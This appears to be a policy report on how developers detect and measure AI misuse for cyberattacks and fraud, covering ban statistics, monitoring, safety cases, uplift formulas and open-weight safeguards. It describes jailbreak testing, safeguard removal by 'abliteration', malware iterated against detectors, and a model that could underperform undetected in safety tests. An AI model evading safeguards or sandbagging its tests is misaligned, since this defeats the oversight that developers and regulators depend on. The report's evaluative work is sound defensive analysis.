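Anthropic gives no figure for the users' losses. It shared its findings with other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores. It doesn't say whether it warned the 25,000 users, and it may have had no way to contact them.

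### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic assesses uplift in its cyber cases by speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define these terms precisely, but its cases suggest the following meanings:

| Measure | Likely meaning | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly an attacker finishes a job | A ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours |
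| Scale | How many targets an attacker can handle | One political hacker tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 |
| Depth | How far an attacker can get into unfamiliar systems and material | Suspected Russian spies analysed stolen software for a drone's vision system and recovered its design, parts list and suppliers |

These examples show what attackers did with Claude, but uplift also depends on what they could have done without it. Three hours is fast, but Anthropic does not say how long the same job would take a similar criminal using other tools. Its investigators judge that such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. They may well be right, but a controlled trial would be stronger evidence.

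A model's degree of autonomy is also a poor indicator of harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

In the Russian case, the spies had AI agents check their malware against security products and rebuild it until no product detected it. The agents could fail many times in private before any victim received the malware, so even a modest success rate could be enough. This makes it less reassuring that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

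### What OpenAI and Google report

*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026), OpenAI's latest threat report on fraud, describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police to collect invented fines. They used a network of ChatGPT accounts to create false identities, translate messages and forge documents such as passports.

The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI says it could not verify those losses. It also says its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. This detail makes OpenAI's report more useful for judging detection than Anthropic's accounts of the ShinyHunters and dating app cases, which leave out how the investigations began.

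Google's reports have a wider scope because its threat intelligence group studies attackers' use of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini, and its security firm Mandiant contributes observations from its fieldwork. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that act on their own. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) had reported the same shift in September. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks.

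Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own cases, which makes the trend more believable. However, all the companies write mainly about notable cases, so their agreement doesn't show how common such attacks are. Google also has a commercial interest, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the November findings alongside a Gemini-based defence product.

### What these reports prove

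A ban shows that detection worked at least once, and often that prevention failed first, but it reveals little about how much misuse the developer missed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It would have caught 83% of such accounts if criminals had 1,000 in total, but only about 8% if they had 10,000. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use, found in 67.3% of the banned accounts, was making attack tools such as malware.

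A rise in bans is equally ambiguous, because crime may have increased, detection may have improved, or one gang may have opened more accounts. The 67.3% figure could also mislead, because help with malware is easier to recognise than many other kinds of help and may be overrepresented among the bans.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Its report has about 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams, but these page counts don't measure how common each type of misuse is.

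Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable was on general sale for only about two of the nine months covered. Anthropic has a more direct sign that Fable's safeguards discourage abuse. Employees of Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities by collecting its answers. When the safeguards spoiled the results, they gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they thought the protections on those models were weaker.

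Published cases of misuse can disprove a safety claim more easily than they can support one. Anthropic identified two undergraduates in a Chinese group that used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A developer that claimed that people with undergraduate training could not do such work with its model would have to explain this case or withdraw the claim. A report without any such case would not prove the claim.

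### Figures that would say more

Developers could publish three kinds of figures to help outsiders judge their monitoring.

**Time to detection** is the time between an account's first clearly harmful request and its ban. The developer should give the median and the slowest tenth of cases, and say how much harm had occurred before the ban. A median of one day would be too slow to stop an intruder who takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours, but excellent for a romance scam that lasts months. The figure leaves out misuse that nobody has found, so a developer that catches only the obvious cases could look fast.

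WhatsApp supplied the lead in OpenAI's Cambodian case. OpenAI had earlier begun investigating another Cambodian scam after a tip from Meta, WhatsApp's parent company (OpenAI, 2025). One of the political influence cases in Anthropic's report also began with an outside tip. These examples show that tips are valuable, but not what share of cases outsiders found first.

The overlap between the two sets of discoveries can also help to estimate how many operations both missed. Suppose outsiders identify 40 criminal operations, and the developer had independently found 20 of them. If the 40 are typical, the developer finds about half of all operations, so if it found 80 in total, there were an estimated 160. The true number is likely to be higher, because careless gangs are easier for everyone to find.

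**Results from planted accounts.** A developer can hire outsiders to imitate criminals without telling its investigators which accounts the outsiders are using. The outsiders would attack only practice networks, and actors would play the victims of their scams. If the developer caught 30 of 50 planted accounts, its measured detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If real criminals were as easy to catch, 832 bans would imply roughly 1,150 to 1,800 criminal accounts in total.

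The test works only if the planted accounts behave like real ones. Some should use API keys that look stolen, and some should split their work across several accounts or chat politely for weeks. Testing only with blunt requests for ransomware would make the monitoring look far better than it is.

### Monitoring without reading customers' data

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping Fable traffic for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that had bought access on the condition of zero data retention. Banks and other regulated firms objected, partly because strict rules govern who may see their confidential material.

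Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, which the company worked out with more than 100 customers. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen logins. They send any alert straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read the records. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta.

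This arrangement suits cases like ShinyHunters, in which criminals used keys stolen from honest companies. A bank that receives an alert about its own key has a strong reason to act, and it knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

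The arrangement is much weaker if the wrongdoer is the customer, because a dishonest company could ignore the alerts, as could a corrupt employee whose job is to read them. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it would recognize a single attack that uses keys from five customers if each customer holds its own records and sees only its own alerts. It could ask customers to pass on a few details of confirmed attacks, such as the intruder's internet address, without sharing their conversations.

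Coverage also has gaps. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no retention. It left its older terms in place for less capable models, so businesses with zero retention can still use those without Anthropic keeping records. Yet the cyber and scam cases in its September report all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Starting with the most dangerous model makes sense, but scammers don't need it. Anthropic's examples of the misuse the new system looks for also don't include fraud.

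Privacy now depends partly on customer type. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models such as Fable, and Anthropic keeps their records.

To show that the system works, Anthropic could stage misuse in the accounts of customers that agree to it. It could publish how often the software raised an alert, how often the customer's staff opened the alert and how long they took to stop the misuse. The alert rate alone would not measure whether anyone read the alerts.

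### Sharing what each company sees

Even with complete records, an AI developer sees only part of most scams, because the advertisement, the private chat and the payment usually pass through different companies. The developer sees some of the words and images but rarely the payment. The bank that handles the payment doesn't see the weeks of conversation that led to it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The dating app studio also used several models, including one from another company to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make the profile pictures. An investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, published in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), found that technology from American companies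 plays a key role in making fraud a global industry.

AI developers have a formal way to share some of what they know. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats of unauthorised access to models or interference with them
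- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive cyber abilities.

This arrangement is useful against hackers because a developer that learns of a new jailbreak can warn its rivals before criminals try it on their models, and can report a network that sells stolen API keys. It is less suited to fraud. The dating app studio needed no jailbreak or dangerous capability to deceive people with friendly conversation, so that deception falls outside the forum's listed examples. Only the studio's use of resellers to get around Anthropic's restrictions clearly resembles the second category.

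Companies can still share information about scams directly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in these cases. A regular exchange would work better if it explicitly covered fraud and included messaging services, app stores and banks. Members could share account identifiers, website addresses and payment details linked to confirmed scams, but not private conversations. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, because one company's false alarm could otherwise get an innocent person banned by every member.

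The companies could test such an exchange by staging a scam across a chatbot, a messaging service and a bank. They would record which company noticed first, how long its warning took to reach the others and whether the warning arrived before the actor playing the victim sent money.

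## Combining the evidence in a safety case

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have capability scores, refusal rates, red-team reports and records of banned accounts. None of these shows by itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To write one, the developer has to explain how its findings together support that conclusion.

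*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies there used to show that a design was safe by following specific rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't mention. Reviewers of a safety case instead assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Ideally, an independent reviewer checks the case before a board or regulator makes the decision.

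### The four parts

A safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The earlier claim about exploits and version 4.1 of an invented model could fill them like this:

| Part | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The outcome that would make the system safe enough | Fewer than one in twenty attackers with undergraduate-level training get a working exploit for a serious flaw published in the previous month |
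| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The testers were at least as skilled as these attackers and faced the same safeguards, so attackers should do no better |
| Evidence | The results and how the developer got them | Sixty testers worked for forty hours each, and all failed |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Ordinary accounts, public safeguards and the first 90 days after release |

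The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A developer can report that sixty testers failed without explaining why those testers resemble criminals. The objective has to be an outcome, so "we followed industry best practice" doesn't qualify. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million. The example's scope includes a year of expected improvements in the tools and instructions people use with the model. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

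Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. This criticism is serious for AI companies because they would be arguing for the safety of products they want to sell. A reviewer can reduce the risk of false assurance by looking for the weakest claim in the argument instead of judging the case by how much evidence it contains.

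### A tree of claims

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed safety case for an imaginary developer. AISI contributed to the work, which aimed to connect test results to release decisions, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The imaginary model is dangerous without safeguards, so its developer can't argue that the model is unable to help attackers.

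The main claim is that the model does not raise a certain kind of risk above a set limit. Three claims support it:

1. The model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
2. With the safeguards and the developer's policies in place, the risk from that path stays below the limit. This in turn depends on three claims:
   - The developer corrects any problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit.
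   - The developer's tests are more likely to overstate than understate the risk over the coming month.
   - Those tests currently put the risk below the limit.
3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The claim about the tests depends on further claims, including that the test requests resemble those attackers would make, that the testers are more skilled than the average novice, and that the model behaves in tests as it does with customers.

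The tree lets a reviewer challenge each claim separately, but it also shows how many claims must all be true. If a case depends on eight independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66% (0.95⁸). Four of the claims in the paper, including the claim that the test requests are representative, rest entirely on expert assessment.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to, so a developer would need newer evidence for this claim. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model with goals of its own would probably have no motive to help novices cause this kind of harm, which still seems sound.

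### How much effort the safeguards cost an attacker

To measure the safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps that lead to harm. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to fulfil as many as possible, in any order and any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each tester, it then plots how many requests the model had fulfilled against the hours the tester had spent trying to get past the safeguards.

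The shape of the curve matters as well as its end point. Suppose two testers each fulfil 20 requests in 40 hours. One spends two hours on every request. The other fulfils none for 38 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 20 in the last two hours. Both averaged two hours per request, but the second tester can now get further answers in minutes and could teach the method to others.

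Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team works out the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. If a tester works for 10 hours and would have lost four accounts that each take five hours to replace, the curve records 30 hours. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team can't use, such as buying stolen documents.

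The hypothetical developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update, so in the test the developer also updates the safeguards each time a tester gets answers to three requests. This assumes that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. That may be true of someone learning slow laboratory work, but it is doubtful for a criminal who can pass each answer straight to a team of AI agents.

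For the claim about version 4.1, the developer could stop here, read each tester's curve at forty hours, and count how many testers had obtained a working exploit by then. But a regulator who wants to know how much damage the model may cause needs another step.

### From effort to expected damage

Clymer and colleagues take this step with what they call an uplift model, which is a set of formulas and not an AI system. They calculate the expected damage per year, or risk, as:

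> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker who invests *t* days will succeed, and *f(t)* describes how many attackers invest each amount of time. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts.

The chance of success depends on what help is available, so *p* has three versions: p₁ without the AI model, p₂ with the unguarded model and p₃ with the safeguarded one. Uplift is the risk calculated with p₃ minus the risk calculated with p₁.

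Safeguards lower the risk by adding time. Suppose an attacker can use two answers a day and needs 60, so the work takes 30 days with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. In general, if an attacker makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day and spends *E(r)* days evading the safeguards:

> p₃(r/Q + E(r)) = p₂(r/Q)

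The red team's curves supply *E(r)*. Experts have to estimate most of the other quantities.

The paper's equation for the risk without AI mistakenly uses p₂ instead of p₁, which the paper defines for this purpose. As printed, the equation would make the uplift from an unguarded model zero, however dangerous the model was.

This invented example uses the corrected version. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $200,000 of damage, and attackers spend 42 days on average. Their chance of success grows by 0.05 percentage points a day without AI and by 0.25 points a day with an unguarded model.

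| Help available | Chance added per day | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.05% | 2.1% | $4.2 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 0.25% | 10.5% | $21.0 million | $16.8 million |
| Safeguards that double the time needed | 0.125% | 5.25% | $10.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Safeguards that triple the time needed | 0.083% | 3.5% | $7.0 million | $2.8 million |

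If the developer has set a limit of $3 million, only the safeguards that triple the time meet it. Safeguards that made the work take five times as long would eliminate the uplift, because attackers would do just as well without the model.

### Testing and correcting after release

These results hold only while the safeguards stay as strong as they were in the test. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their imaginary developer commit to three policies.

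The developer tests both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks and some share what they find, so the red team keeps testing for months. It may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on criminal markets with a novice's budget. The developer also buys jailbreaks itself if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

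If the tests indicate that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

The one-month period was chosen arbitrarily, then tested in a simulation to see whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, which would leave the developer enough time. The risk rises gradually because attackers who are nearly finished when the jailbreak appears get only a few days of help without safeguards.

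The invented example above leaves much less time. If every attempt lasts exactly 42 days and does its damage at the end, each day of unguarded help after a universal jailbreak appears adds about $333,000 to the yearly rate of uplift. That rate rises from $2.8 million to above the $3 million limit in less than a day, and reaches $16.8 million after six weeks. Even if the safeguards had previously cut the uplift to zero, it would pass the limit after seven and a half days. A month would therefore be too long to wait before restricting access, and this developer would need to be able to do so within a week.

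The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. A widely shared jailbreak would probably lead more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled, the uplift would eventually reach $33.6 million.

### How well the argument works for cyberattacks

The inputs are mostly guesses. In the example, the safeguards that triple the time pass only if there are no more than about 1,070 attempts a year, and nobody can count failed cyberattacks that precisely. The model would also fail if attackers' chance of success without AI were estimated to grow by only 0.03 points a day, because the uplift would then be about $4.5 million.

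Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their formulas a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Developers can choose pessimistic inputs, but the paper warns that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. This defence is fair if the developer publishes a range of results and shows which inputs would reverse its decision, but poor if the developer relies on a single figure just under the limit. Comparisons between safeguards are more dependable. In the example, tripling the time cuts the expected damage by two-thirds, whatever the number of attempts or the damage from each one.

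Skilled attackers are a more serious problem because the argument depends on the claim that only novices matter. That claim is hard to believe for a model like Astra, which can break into hardened products, and Anthropic's reports describe experienced criminals and suspected spies using weaker models. A developer would have to add a separate branch to the safety case for each of these groups, with its own testers and time estimates.

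Professional gangs can also reuse a jailbreak across many attacks. One that takes 40 days to find adds 40 days to a single attack, but less than half a day per attack if the gang uses it for a hundred. The formula treats every attempt as independent, so it doesn't account for this reuse unless the developer divides the time spent finding the jailbreak by the number of attacks. Frequent updates help by limiting how often a gang can reuse a jailbreak.

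Some attacks are also too fast for this method. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, but one ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They concede that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough to stop such harm, and they leave the problem to future work. Because a promise to correct problems within a month is almost irrelevant to fast intrusions, a developer needs evidence that it can block requests and suspend accounts during an attack.

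The method suits slower work by less skilled people, such as a novice's attempt to write an exploit or build malware. Experts can list most of the requests this work would involve, many of which are recognisably harmful, and testers can measure the hours needed to get each answer. Where there are too many routes to test, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model to do those, they probably can't get it to do more blatantly harmful ones.

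### Adapting the argument to fraud

That shortcut fails for fraud because some scam tasks are indistinguishable from legitimate work. The dating app studio, for example, spent almost no time evading refusals. A red team's curve for messages like the studio's would rise steeply from the first minute, so the safeguards would get almost no credit under the formula.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. A single well-written email about a supplier's "new" bank account could cost a company a lot of money. Long romance scams need many more requests, but they break a different assumption, that attackers gain nothing from requests beyond a fixed number per day. Each extra conversation gives a scammer another chance to find a victim.

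A version for fraud should therefore measure volume instead of time. The invented gang in the earlier example made an average of $100 per conversation. With a model, it went from 200 conversations a month to 5,000, an uplift of $480,000 a month. If account bans and limits on use held the gang to 400 conversations a month, the uplift would be $20,000.

To estimate this effect, testers could run staged scams and record how many conversations they complete, and how much they spend, before the developer bans their accounts. Continuous testing and the separate test of account bans would therefore be very useful for assessing fraud risk, while the set of harmful requests would be much less useful.

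The calculation can also include protections outside the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures to make society more resilient can lower either an attacker's chance of success or the damage from each success. If banks stopped half of the gang's payments, the uplift would fall from $480,000 to $240,000. A developer should count this benefit only if it has evidence that banks stop those payments, because otherwise it could make its product look safer just by assuming that they do.

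### How far developers have adopted safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as "nascent", and developers' practice is too. Most developers have a safety framework that covers all their advanced models. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company assesses models covered by California's and the European Union's AI laws. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must also show that a particular model is safe enough, and why following the framework is sufficient to make it so.

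Most such arguments that developers have promised concern the model's own behaviour rather than misuse. For example, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's plan to make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

OpenAI made its most detailed commitments after its models broke into Hugging Face. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

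卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the checks in OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. After the training team writes its safety case, another colleague looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI plans to pause the affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the case.

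The dissenting report answers the complaint that safety cases give false assurance particularly well, because it makes someone responsible for finding the weakest claim. But these guidelines cover training, and OpenAI had not finished implementing them when it published them. Its Preparedness Framework from April 2025 has a weaker check on releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A developer that lets each senior reviewer veto a training run could reasonably let them veto a release too.

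OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, extends formal reviews to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes on sale. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Together with OpenAI's outside tests and monitoring, these reviews provide many parts of a safety case for misuse, but an internal review doesn't let outsiders examine the argument.

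The nearest public equivalent to a safety case may be OpenAI's explanation of its plans for Astra in September 2026. OpenAI first described the model's abilities, then the safeguards those abilities required and how well those safeguards resisted abuse. This follows the order of a safety case, but the explanation has no measurable objective, so readers can't tell which result would have stopped the release.

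On 30 November, OpenAI called for rules that would require all developers to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of ability (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify the first level or the evidence needed to pass, and OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Even if other developers agree to the proposal, they would not yet have to produce a safety case about cyberattacks or fraud.

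## Giving assurance for models with downloadable weights

A safety case for a hosted model depends on safeguards that run on the developer's own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Amazon have published weights too.

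### What the developer gives up

Once people run their own copies of a model, the developer can't see what they ask, check who they are or ban them. It can publish classifiers alongside the model, but users can leave them switched off. It also can't repair or withdraw the copies that people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

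Refusal training stays in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but users can remove it. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes one method, "abliteration", which removes a model's capacity to refuse. Some open models refuse little even before they are modified. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

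Hosting companies can still provide some protection. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, so most users have to rent computers or buy access from a company that runs it. That company can check its customers and ban them. But criminals can choose the least careful host, and smaller models soon catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year.

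The developer therefore needs a different kind of claim. A 90-day limit makes no sense for a file that people may keep for years and use with better tools. The claim also has to allow for attackers who retrain the model:

> A skilled team with three months and $1 million of computing cannot retrain this model to solve more of a fixed set of exploit tasks than the best model already available for download on release day could solve if retrained with the same effort.

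### Retraining a model for harm before release

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

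The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. The team then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, giving it hacking tools and web access but blocking websites that gave away the answers.

This extra training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The score stayed below that of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below the High threshold. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated networks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private on downloaded source code, but would risk discovery on a live network.

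According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. Because this inability argument allowed for tampering, it is much stronger than a count of the released version's refusals. Its main weakness was that the training puzzles included no real zero-days and the tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have done better. Most of the model's failures came from general faults such as poor time management. A better agent would have far fewer of these, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

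The method is still useful, but few developers seem to have adopted it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument can try to keep it from learning dangerous skills. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the training documents by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. A gentler version used a classifier late in training to keep some harmless documents that the stricter filter would have dropped.

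The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

This is impressive for a filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but overcoming it may not cost an attacker much. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the text the models originally learned from. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though retraining could be harder if the right text is hard to find. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that the researchers supplied in the prompt, so an attacker can skip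 the retraining and paste in a manual. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and also regularly adjusted its weights during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. Compared with filtering alone, this multiplied the amount of medical text an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model by more than 20. The model had only 1 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on one with 3 trillion.

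Tamper-resistant defences also tend to prove weaker than claimed when outsiders test them. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report defences that survive retraining on thousands of examples or more, while outside red teams have usually broken them within several hundred steps. Results are also hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open models. A developer that relies on tamper resistance should let outsiders choose the attacks, since a defence may resist only the ones its designers had in mind.

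Filtering would probably not work as well for hacking. A model can write good software without knowledge of virology, but finding and exploiting flaws requires much the same understanding of code as fixing them. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question.

Filtering the training data removes almost nothing that would help with fraud, because scammers mainly need friendly conversation. Once the weights are published, the developer also can't limit how many conversations each user runs. The developer of an open model can offer little assurance about scams except that other models already give the same help.

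### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores show

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest test so far of filtering training material to limit a model's cyber skills. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise with further training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

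Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test. The model gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to run code of its choice, with the software's protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
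|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the safeguard, which developers rarely do, but the safeguard's effect is small. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A persistent attacker could probably make up the difference with more attempts. If each attempt were independent and all tasks equally hard, solving 81% of tasks within three attempts would imply a success rate of about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the version without the cuts solved in three. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others, so extra attempts would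 help less than this estimate suggests.

The cuts may also have come too late to be durable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept any hacking knowledge already in K3. O'Brien and colleagues got their strong results by filtering data from the start of training.

To show more, Moonshot would have to retrain the released model on public security material and report how much computing it took to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%. If that retraining costs only a few thousand dollars, the cuts protect only against attackers who don't bother to do it. Readers also need to know how many tasks the test contains. With 100 tasks, and treating the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.5-point gap would run from about zero to 19 points. Scores on ordinary coding with and without the cuts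 would show how much the safeguard reduced the model's usefulness to honest users.

Outsiders have since tested the released model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than AISI's older ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. The result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a very capable tool for attackers after the cuts, but measuring how much the cuts helped would require testing the uncut version too. In June, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 on security grounds, yet within five months of that model's release, anyone could download a model of similar ability.

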